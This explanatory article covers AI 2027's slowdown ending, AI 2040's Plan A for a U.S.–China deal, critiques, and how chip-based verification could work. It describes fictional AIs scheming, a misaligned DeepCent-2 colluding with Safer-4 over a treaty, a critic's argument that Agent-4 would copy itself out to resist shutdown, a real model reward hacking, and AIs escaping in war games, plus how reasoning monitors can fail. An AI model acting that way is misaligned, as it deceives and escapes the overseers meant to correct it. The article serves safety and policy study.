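OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which is based on an older model and reasons in English. The engineers don't train it to make its reasoning look good, because that could teach it to hide its real reasoning. They add software that rewords the reasoning as the model produces it, so that the model can't pass hidden messages in its choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies of the model make, explain and carry out the plans.

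Safer-1 is much less capable than Agent-4. It is also misaligned, because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's, but it can't plot much without people noticing, which makes it useful for experiments. The researchers try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts, compare them with the goals they intended, and try again. They also put more resources into alignment. Among other changes, *AI 2027* suggests spending 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%. AIs do all the coding and most of the intellectual work, while people read the reports and argue about what to do next.

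In January 2028 this produces Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. From then on, each model oversees the next:

| Model | Date in the story | Research speed-up | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September–October 2027 | 50x, then 70x | No | No, and it is scheming |
| Safer-1 | October–November 2027 | 20x | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 in October | Yes | Yes |
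| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | No, but Safer-2 can | Its safety case convinces the researchers |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | No | Yes, but people can't confirm it |

OpenBrain therefore needs about three months to regain the capability it had in October. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the racing ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so the slowdown delays it by about four months in total.

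Even this short delay uses up OpenBrain's lead. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. The other companies' leaders accept this in exchange for a role in the merged project. By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent have similarly capable models. China wants both countries to slow down, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and they reach no agreement.

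### Back to the race, and the deal

With five times as much computing power as DeepCent, OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again. Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, and it speeds up research 200x, compared with 150x for DeepCent's model. Safer-3 estimates that with more time it could reduce the remaining risk of losing control of its successors. It advises the President that he could do nothing, race, or make a deal with China, and he chooses to race.

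People who want to stop at human level would have stopped here, or at Safer-2, when OpenBrain had an AI that could do research and that people had good reason to trust. Instead, the company passes through this range in about two months. Safer-4, which arrives in April, is vastly smarter than the best humans in every field. Some alignment researchers beg for more time because the AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain continues.

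By the summer the two superintelligences are effectively conducting diplomacy. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned and offers to betray China. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and they write a treaty that humans will find acceptable. To enforce the treaty, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run only that AI. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the public treaty. Both countries then start replacing their chips with the new ones. Around 2030 the AIs help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and most countries join a world government that the United States controls.

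### What its writers claim for it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the racing ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same starting point, to describe what they saw as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They think the committee was right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. They also say that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. AI Futures Project describes it as a guess at how people might muddle through with "luck, rude awakenings, pivots, intense technical alignment effort, and virtuous people winning power struggles". The team says that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

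Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave more background in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team spent a while trying to write a slowdown that would succeed even if alignment took more than two or three months to solve, but every version seemed unrealistic because a long slowdown needed geopolitical conditions they found hard to believe in. They kept the hopeful ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain of disaster. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should. The team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes that the two governments agree on a long slowdown.

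### Whether people could trust what they read

The plan depends on the model's written reasoning being a faithful record of how it makes decisions. There is some evidence that monitoring this reasoning works. OpenAI researchers caught a model hacking its grading system partly because it wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and its story should be more optimistic.

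But reading a model's reasoning becomes a less reliable check if researchers keep changing the training until the reasoning looks right. As an invented example, suppose researchers try 100 training methods, ten of which produce an aligned model, and this check catches 95% of the misaligned models. The ten aligned models and four or five misaligned ones will then pass, so a model that passes has about a 69% chance of being aligned. If only one of the 100 methods works, one aligned model and about five misaligned ones will pass, and the chance falls to about 17%. Researchers who test many methods need either a very accurate check or several independent ones.

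Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related objection. He approves of keeping the reasoning in English, rewording it and not training it directly, but he thinks that selecting hard for AIs that seem safe still amounts to training against the signal that is supposed to reveal misalignment. OpenBrain's selection is less direct than punishing bad thoughts, but it could have a similar effect over enough rounds.

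The method also works directly for only two models. From Safer-3 onwards, people have to trust Safer-2's account of what the new model is thinking. OpenBrain had already used Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. Agent-3 more or less tried to align its successor, but it couldn't tell success from failure, and the company wasn't willing enough to give up performance for safety. Safer-2 is better aligned than Agent-3 was, so its reports are more honest, but it may still not understand a much smarter model.

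### Whether slower models could keep up

OpenBrain makes progress less than a third as fast with Safer-1 as it did with Agent-4. It can slow down this much only because it started with a lead and then gets the other American companies' computing power. The government obtains that power through a merger that takes weeks instead of years, because the rival companies file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their chips.

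In his response to the scenario, Harms expected the leading American companies to stay very close together and thought that China might match or even lead the United States by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of chips. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that he also now thought the race was closer than he had realised, but he still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would be a couple of months ahead in a few years. Without such a lead, OpenBrain would fall behind as soon as it switched to Safer-1.

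DeepCent shows what might happen to a company without enough of a lead to slow down. Its leaders suspect that their own model is misaligned too, so they look for an alignment method that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and DeepCent adopts a method that everyone present thinks will probably work, but it fails.

### Whether a few months are enough

Safer-1 makes algorithmic progress 20 times faster, so three months of work would give five years' worth of progress, but people still have to read and understand the alignment results. OpenBrain brings in more people to help, and several schools of thought compete within the project. AI 2027 suggests that this reduces groupthink, although new researchers also need time to learn the systems.

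The story also assumes that the first serious attempt succeeds. If Safer-2 had turned out to be misaligned in January, OpenBrain would have needed another round of research with no lead left. Lifland said the people in the slowdown ending could not be very confident that things would go well, because the intelligence explosion was still uncomfortably fast. Because of that speed, the ending also offers little guidance on what a much longer pause could achieve.

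### Who controls the AIs

Once OpenBrain's AIs reliably follow human orders, it matters a great deal whose orders they follow. The expanded Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. All members must approve any change to the AIs' written rules, and members can read the logs of every conversation with the models so that nobody can secretly use a superintelligence to plot against the others.

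These rules restrain members from acting against each other but do little to protect everyone else. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. During the 2028 election the committee gives both parties equal access to the AIs, partly out of principle and partly because members fear that a whistleblower would reveal any favouritism. The public knows little about the committee, and the Vice President argues that Congress would be too slow to do the committee's job. According to the AI Futures Project, the committee must eventually either give up its power or use its AIs to weaken or end democracy. The project considers both plausible and doesn't choose between them.

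The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51* lists concentration of power, deceptive AIs and the international race among the main risks in the scenario. Merging the American projects helps with the race, but it concentrates power further and leaves fewer outsiders who could notice a mistake. A project could set its rules earlier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can start, and a board of technical experts with binding authority. Developers would also need a safety case before each new stage. In the scenario, the worried researchers have to prove that Agent-4 is dangerous, and they get a slowdown only after a leak, a public outcry and a 6–4 vote.

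### The critics

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Harms calls the racing ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says that the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't mind hopeful stories, but he wants them clearly labeled. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously enough to build a fundamentally different kind of AI, and expects them to ask for better oversight instead. He also finds the calm American election implausible. He expects that if one country stopped and went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. He thinks that if both paused, opponents of the pause would take the models to other countries and continue development there.

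His strongest objection is that Agent-4 gives up too easily. He argues that it would have read *AI 2027* and prepared for a shutdown by copying itself out of its data centre. In the scenario, Agent-4 is patient because OpenBrain will let it build Agent-5 as long as it seems aligned. That reason disappears when the committee votes to slow down. At that point Agent-4 still runs the company's cybersecurity, and OpenBrain even enlists it to help train Safer-1, believing that it can keep Agent-4 under control.

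In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by Steven Veld that explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. Veld thinks it plausible that an AI as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". His scenario soon diverges from the original, even though it assumes that alignment is slightly easier.

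Harms would prefer to pause before AIs can improve themselves, without waiting for evidence of scheming, and he thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work. The pause could last for decades, since he believes that people who reached 2050 without handing control to AI would probably be safe. They would have to solve most of the world's problems without advanced AI, but he argues that researchers can already do useful alignment work on existing models. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, people stop only after finding signs of sabotage, lose about four months, and depend on AIs for most of the research.

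### How the timetable has held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 on the measures they could quantify had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. If that pace continued throughout, the 30 months between the scenario's publication and the committee's vote would become about 46, moving the vote to early 2029.

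The AI Futures Project had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It told a reader that it had made the estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. The gap may have since narrowed, because METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic implies a research speed-up close to the one in the scenario.

Real events will also be less orderly than the story. Lifland told AXRP that the team probably should have included more wild events. He gave the example of an event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is about 60%. A war or financial crash might delay the committee's decision by years, giving governments more time to prepare or leaving OpenBrain with no lead when the decision came.

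## A slowdown agreed between the United States and China

In *AI 2027*, distrust keeps the United States and China from agreeing to slow down. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as an attempt to get past that distrust. In it, the American government has unusual foresight and makes only good choices. Other countries behave as the team thinks they really would, and try to thwart the United States whenever that serves their interests.

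### The terms of the deal

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 election, and the winner must decide how to respond to an approaching intelligence explosion. Short scenarios also cover Plans B, C and D, and Plan B now includes sabotage of Chinese AI projects. In all three, the United States tries to negotiate with China, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China check whether American companies are complying. Under Plan A, the United States accepts inspection of its own data centres.

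Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the deal's four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours). The two countries forbid rapid intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. They make companies publish how they train their most powerful models. They let companies in other countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI. They also make sure they can undo the growth in computing power if the agreement fails.

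The agreement would work by controlling the supply and use of advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips, and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. According to Astral Codex Ten, both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories. The governments would also trace nearly all existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably check rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

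Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train and sell AIs in these data centres, but they have to stay under the shared ceiling on capability. The two countries have to agree on how to measure capability, and the companies' trouble with their own thresholds suggests that this would be hard.

Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and everyone can see what each country allows. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company working on AIs that learn continually on the job, which might make them much more capable and break existing alignment methods. Foreign researchers would notice the work in the published logs and object. If the Chinese regulator still thought the work was safe, the United States could threaten tariffs or extra controls, as in other disputes. Over a year or two, most countries with major AI programmes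 or important parts of the chip supply chain would join the arrangement.

Critics disagree about whether this is too loose or too rigid. A member of the AI Futures Project, replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design for international governance, but still considered case-by-case bargaining, backed by open research and a credible threat, a big improvement on the present. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The team argued the opposite in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. It seems right about the regulations, since the deal settles very few of them in advance. Krier's objection applies better to the chips, because undoing joint control over their supply and moving the data centres again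 would be slow and expensive.

### The timetable

The scenario includes two complete stops, with several years of cautious progress between them.

| Years | What AI can do | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI agents do much of the coding, but people still have to manage them | Politicians propose increasingly drastic measures |
| 2029 | Companies are about a year from automating AI research | They make the deal and stop all new training for about six months while they set up inspections |
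| Early 2030s | AIs improve steadily | They raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | AIs match top human experts in nearly every profession | They stop raising the ceiling |
| Around 2040 | AIs are aligned, and superintelligence follows | They give aligned AIs a veto over the most dangerous decisions |

Without the deal, AI would have reached the level of top experts in 2030. Slow progress under the deal delays this by several years, and the second stop then holds AI at that level while huge numbers of AIs work on alignment. If they don't succeed, the stop can continue indefinitely.

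Aligned AIs hold a veto in the scenario because any deal between governments can collapse. Astral Codex Ten describes a division between a "policy layer", which people keep, and a "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. The American president and the Chinese leader would still run their countries day to day, but if one of them tried to launch the missiles without good reason, an aligned AI would refuse. People would therefore have to trust the AIs with their survival before anybody built superintelligence.

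A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that AI could stay at expert level for so long. He argues that if millions of such AIs were working, somebody would produce superintelligence within a few years despite the agreement. That could happen if a company can take the last step with little computing power or without noticing. The published research logs reduce the risk of an unnoticed step, because rival companies would be reading them.

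### Why growth stays so high

Under Plan A, the world economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, even though the governments are deliberately holding AI back. Kokotajlo attributes this to expert-level AIs effectively being a new population of workers. A human population grows by a couple of per cent a year at most, while factories could double the number of AI workers once or twice a year. At first these workers can only do desk jobs, but they take over physical work too as factories build more robots.

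An example shows why the effect is small at first. Suppose there is one AI worker for every 100 human workers, and the number of AI workers doubles every year while the number of human workers stays the same. If output grows in line with the total workforce, the economy grows by about 1% in the first year, 24% in the sixth, 56% in the eighth and 91% in the eleventh. Once AIs make up nearly the whole workforce, the economy grows almost as fast as the number of AIs.

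The governments in the scenario decide that even this is too fast, and limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and selling permits. They give the revenue to their citizens as a dividend. Unequal growth is one of their worries. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would become nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. The governments also confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the countries monitor, so that nobody can use a cancer-cure laboratory to make a new pathogen.

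The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, during which the economy could grow only about fourfold. The dividend seems to outpace the economy because the governments tie it to the production of computing power, which grows much faster than anything else. The scenario estimates that world output grows about 200-fold over the whole decade, an average of 70% a year, according to a reader who quotes it in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

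Growth on that scale requires AIs and robots to replace people almost completely. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in everything the economy produces, and couldn't do it any faster, output could rise at most tenfold, even if everyone moved into the remaining human jobs. For 200-fold growth, people's share of the work would have to fall to half a per cent. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the team's advice, describes the story as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and predicts that the real world will be stranger and harder to understand.

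The growth estimate matters politically because it lets supporters promise most of the benefits of fast AI progress. If the estimate is far too high, the world could still grow richer under Plan A, but it would be harder to persuade people who fear losing those benefits to support it. The dividend would also provide less money to make up for lost jobs.

### Why the two countries might agree

Kokotajlo doesn't think China would accept the deal today. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side, which gives them little reason to sign. He thinks this could change if they saw enough incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to become frightened of AI itself. They might also sign if they realised that America's advantage in computing power will keep it ahead and that being even six months behind in a race to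 superintelligence could be disastrous, because an enforced tie would then be better for them than losing.

The United States may be harder to persuade than China, because Kokotajlo guesses that it is more likely to take loss of control seriously but also more likely to feel safe while it is ahead. His case to a sceptical American official mentions AI risk only briefly. He argues that a race could leave one company or one president with an army of AIs that nobody could oppose, which should worry anyone who wants America to remain a democracy. A race could also start a war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose all its influence might attack before that happened. The United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout the scenario.

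Chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. China would have to show where its chips are, which it couldn't do if smugglers had scattered them and its government didn't know where they were. So Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls on AI chips or repeal them.

The AI Futures Project gives a Chinese covert project less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of its blog replies that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. That motive would make China more likely to sign, but less likely to do so in good faith. The objection doesn't defeat the plan by itself, because the team designed the deal for two countries that each expect the other to cheat. China would also have to accept a ceiling on its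 own companies and American inspectors in its data centres.

### What happens if the deal collapses

A failed deal could be more dangerous than no deal because of the hardware overhang. By 2033 developers might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power. In Kokotajlo's example, a company that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033, even without counting what researchers had learned in between.

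The team's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal, returning both to roughly the computing power they had in 2029. New chips could have kill switches, so that each country's chips work only while they keep receiving codes from the other. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's centres, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before the soldiers arrived.

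The team recommends using both methods, since engineers might find a way around a kill switch. Destroying data centres abroad is also less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Northern Virginia. Kokotajlo doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia as hosts, and thinks some countries would compete to host the data centres because it would give them jobs and power over AI. But nobody wants North Korea to be able to switch off the world's chips, and deciding which countries can would take long negotiations.

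Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve itself, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the threat to destroy a violator's data centres is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country under nuclear attack has little left to protect by holding back. But if China broke the AI agreement, America would still have its own data centres, and would lose them if it destroyed China's. China might therefore bet that America would do nothing.

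The bet can be put in simple terms. Suppose that ignoring the violation leads to a disaster with probability *q*, that the disaster would cost America *L*, and that losing its own new data centres would cost *C*. Ignoring any other considerations, America gains by retaliating only if

*q* > *C* / *L*

If losing the data centres would do a tenth as much damage as the disaster, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to justify retaliation. If the economy depends on AI so heavily that the loss would do half as much damage as the disaster, America would wait until disaster was more likely than not. Under Plan A the economy depends more on AI every year, so the damage from losing the data centres, *C*, keeps rising, and a violator can take bigger risks without provoking a response. But the violator would also lose more if it misjudged America's threshold, which gives both countries a growing reason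 to keep the deal.

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and wants them to be, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's chips over a trade dispute. He also accepts that the threat could fail. In his example, after some real progress on alignment, a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI lets companies start recursive self-improvement. Other governments doubt the safety case, but not enough to wreck their own economies, so they let it happen and hope it goes well. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because scientists would have had several more years to study alignment.

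That reply does not resolve Davidson's main worry, which is that the new chips would make the final race much faster and that governments would be least willing to destroy them when unsure how dangerous the race was.

### The odds, and how it could go wrong

The team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. The chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe is therefore 4 to 17%. He recommends it anyway because he thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not under present conditions. Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under Plan A is lower, but it covers only AI takeover.

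These judgements can change quickly. By the time Kokotajlo discussed the plan on Lawfare's podcast, he had already revised his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

The team worries most that a regulator will approve a dangerous AI. They think this is most likely in the first years, before officials have learned much. Publishing the research should help, because a company that wants its rival stopped has an incentive to point out flaws in the rival's safety case. Kokotajlo compares this to a court with a lawyer on each side. The team's second biggest worry is that the deal will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

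The team has also played out the plan in war games, in which people take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. In roughly ten of about 100 games, the United States and China had already agreed informally to something like Plan A at the start. Those games went much better on average, though in one the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. In many of the others, the two governments decided to shut AI down only after an AI had escaped. Three or four of those ended with most of the world's data centres switched off, a small covert project still running, and a rogue AI hiding on scattered laptops.

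The games are good for finding problems that nobody had planned for. They are weak evidence about probabilities, because ten games is a small sample and the person playing the AIs usually decides whether they are aligned. The better results also come from games that skip the hardest step, getting the two governments to agree.

### Limiting chips and letting algorithms advance

Davidson would reverse Plan A's main choice by banning all or nearly all new data centres and letting researchers keep improving algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, nobody would have a stockpile of chips to use, and companies would need a long time to build new data centres. His plan resembles the "Plan A*" that a Lightcone contributor suggested, and Kokotajlo calls it very reasonable.

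Kokotajlo still prefers to let chips accumulate, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. He also suspects that misalignment comes more from new kinds of AI than from larger numbers of existing ones, so capping chips while leaving research unrestricted would speed up the more dangerous kind of progress. Safe AI may also be inefficient. If an AI that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much computing power as one that doesn't, a world with plenty of chips could supply it within a year or two, while a world with a fixed number of chips would get only a tenth of the work done.

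The disagreement is partly about whether governments would destroy the chips. If they would, letting the chips accumulate under Plan A has little downside. If they wouldn't, Davidson's version is safer if the deal collapses, though Kokotajlo's is safer as long as the deal lasts.

In two of the war games, governments limited the computing power available for AI development but couldn't see how companies used it. They kept tightening the limits, so few people could work with the AIs and the AIs did little alignment research. A few years later a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. This counts against crude limits more than against Davidson's plan, which could combine limits with open research.

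In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's chips running while switching off another's. Buterin would support this only if he became convinced that making companies legally liable for harm wasn't enough.

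His pause would switch off most of the AI workers that Plan A relies on, so people would have to do nearly all the preparation themselves. He argues that a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That might be true of improving cyberdefences or stockpiling protective equipment, but it is less convincing for alignment, because an emergency would not by itself produce the missing ideas.

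### Halting progress in capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping AI progress altogether. The plan also begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power that anybody may use to train an AI, and track chips to enforce the limit. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The restrictions would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

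Under Plan A, companies publish their training methods so that others can check and learn from them. Under the institute's agreement, the same discoveries would be dangerous, because each improvement in algorithms lets someone train a more capable AI within the computing limit. Its enforcers would therefore have to watch researchers as well as data centres, but they wouldn't need to judge whether a human-level AI was scheming, because nobody would build one.

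The researchers think that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. The institute has described a more gradual path, in which governments first build an "Off Switch" (the legal and technical means to restrict AI) and coordinate a halt later.

Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a shutdown, is closer to the institute's agreement than to Plan A. It allows the use of existing AIs, and even new data centres to serve customers with them, but forbids creating new AIs. Kokotajlo would switch to something like it if he became convinced that governments could keep an agreement for several decades. He doubts that they can, and progress would resume at full speed when a shutdown ended.

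Covert projects also worry him more under Plan S. Under Plan A, the public projects keep advancing and can stay ahead of a hidden one. If they stopped, a hidden project would eventually overtake them. The difference between the plans would be greatest if governments also dismantled the chip industry. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside Plan A's data centres, but could be a decisive advantage in a world that had stopped making chips.

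Kokotajlo acknowledges that anyone who thinks regulators can't reliably tell a safe expert-level AI from a dangerous one has a strong reason to prefer a halt. The choice between Plan A and a halt therefore depends on how well two doubtful institutions would work, the regulator that approves new AIs under Plan A and the treaty that has to last for decades under a halt.

### Arms control and present politics

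Astral Codex Ten cites two arms-control agreements as reasons not to rely on a long delay, and both failed for political reasons. Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Good inspections can't save an agreement that a new government no longer wants, and Plan A would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036.

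Kokotajlo thinks AI gives governments better reasons for restraint than nuclear weapons did. AI could turn against the country that built it, which warheads are very unlikely to do, and it could help a president become a dictator at home, which is hard to do with warheads. But everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb does before the superpowers negotiated limits, whereas the dangers he describes are still mostly predictions. Leaders will be persuaded by them only if they believe the predictions.

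He prefers a comparison with the Second World War. The Soviet Union was on hostile terms with the Western countries until Germany invaded it, then became their ally within months. American and Soviet officials planned the war together while Soviet spies were stealing nuclear secrets. He expects Plan A to look more like that, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, than like a treaty that each side signs and then carries out separately. The comparison holds only if both governments recognise a common enemy, and in his war games they usually did so too late.

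The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Trump had ruled out holding the technology back. He will have left office by the time the scenario's deal begins, so his views matter mainly for how much the United States prepares before then. Kokotajlo finds some encouragement in the administration's record. After treating almost any AI regulation as harmful, it abruptly ordered export controls that stopped the deployment of a Claude model because of fears that people could bypass the model's safeguards. Vice President JD Vance also read the first scenario, according to Axios.

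The two governments have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could give officials the regular contact that Kokotajlo has in mind, but on a much smaller scale and far short of having inspectors in each other's data centres.

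Some readers think the scenario misjudges politicians. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that American politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government frightened of AI would take over the companies. He said the Defense Production Act offers a legal route, and that a takeover would be easier to explain to voters than a treaty. He also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Nationalisation could make a deal with China easier, since Beijing would be dealing with a single owner, but it would undermine Plan A's aim of spreading AI among many companies.

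### Regulating at home first

AI researcher Richard Ngo changed Kokotajlo's mind with an objection in *Selective optimism: A critique of AI 2040*. In Kokotajlo's summary, the scenario's assumption that America can regulate AI only if China does concedes too much, because many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo now wishes the team had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks China would take the request more seriously from a country that had already accepted the burden of regulation.

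He suggests starting with computing budgets. The leading companies spend perhaps half of their computing power on research and training. He guesses that AI progress would slow by 25 to 50% if the law limited that share to 20% and reserved the rest for customers. Customers might also pay slightly less, because more chips would be available to serve them. He expects China to catch up only a little, since its companies copy so much from American ones.

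The order matters because he thinks AI is as likely as not to have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but in the scenario the United States and China make their deal in 2029. If he is right, a deal made on that schedule has about an even chance of coming after the intelligence explosion has begun. The United States could limit its companies' research computing before then without China's consent.

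## How a slowdown could be verified

Two governments that distrust each other will keep to a slowdown only while each can see that the other is doing the same. Companies that agreed on a shared limit would have the same problem. In both cases, inspectors would have to confirm that operators are using known data centres as declared, and that nobody is running a large number of AI chips in secret.

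Inspectors would concentrate on chips because they are the easiest part of AI to find. Somebody has to manufacture, ship and power them, whereas anyone can copy code or a research idea in seconds. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two methods that rely on this, controlling where AI hardware goes and building controls into its design. Small devices are harder to deal with. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed rules for AI in mobile equipment such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A slowdown at human level largely avoids these obstacles, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in data centres.

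### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on interviews with 18 experts to work out how such inspections could operate. They considered only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so their scheme would leave most universities and small companies alone. Their working paper had not yet been through peer review. They divide the job into four checks:

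- The declared models and their outputs really come from the work the operator reported.
- The models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- The reported work accounts for everything the known data centres did.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

Suppose a company declares that a centre with 100,000 chips spent March answering customers' questions with an approved model. Inspectors would pick some answers at random and check that the approved model gives the same answers to the same questions. They would also test the model to check that it is below the agreed ceiling. If the answers account for only 70,000 chips' worth of work and the power meters show the whole centre running, they would ask what the other 30,000 chips were doing. They would also look for chips the company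 never declared.

### Six layers of inspection

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of inspection. In principle, each could verify compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

One layer uses security features inside the chips. Many AI chips already check that their basic software carries an approved signature, and some can encrypt data while they work on it. With further development, a chip could keep a log of its own activity for confidential analysis. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of any layer. But a manufacturer could build in a secret way around the log, so China would have to trust American-designed chips and the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Engineers can't yet reliably check that a finished chip matches its published design. Some existing chips may also be too insecure for this, and governments would need to replace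 them.

A second layer puts network taps on the cables between chips. These devices copy the data passing through, and inspectors compare it with the work the operator declared. Both countries could examine the taps before installing them. They could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre with power meters and similar sensors outside the chips. They would rerun parts of a declared training run on their own secure computers, check whether the results match, and add up how much computing all the declared work should have taken. An operator might write code that passes a partial rerun but does something else the rest of the time, and researchers still need to develop tests to catch this.

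The other three layers rely on people. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies. These methods have precedents and need little new technology, so they could start first. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. For example, suppose 1,000 people know about a hidden project and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reveals it in the first year is about 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5%. A government could weaken all three layers by threatening the families of anyone who talks.

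Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and paying people to try to defeat the tools, so that governments don't test the tools for the first time during a crisis.

### Letting AIs run but not train

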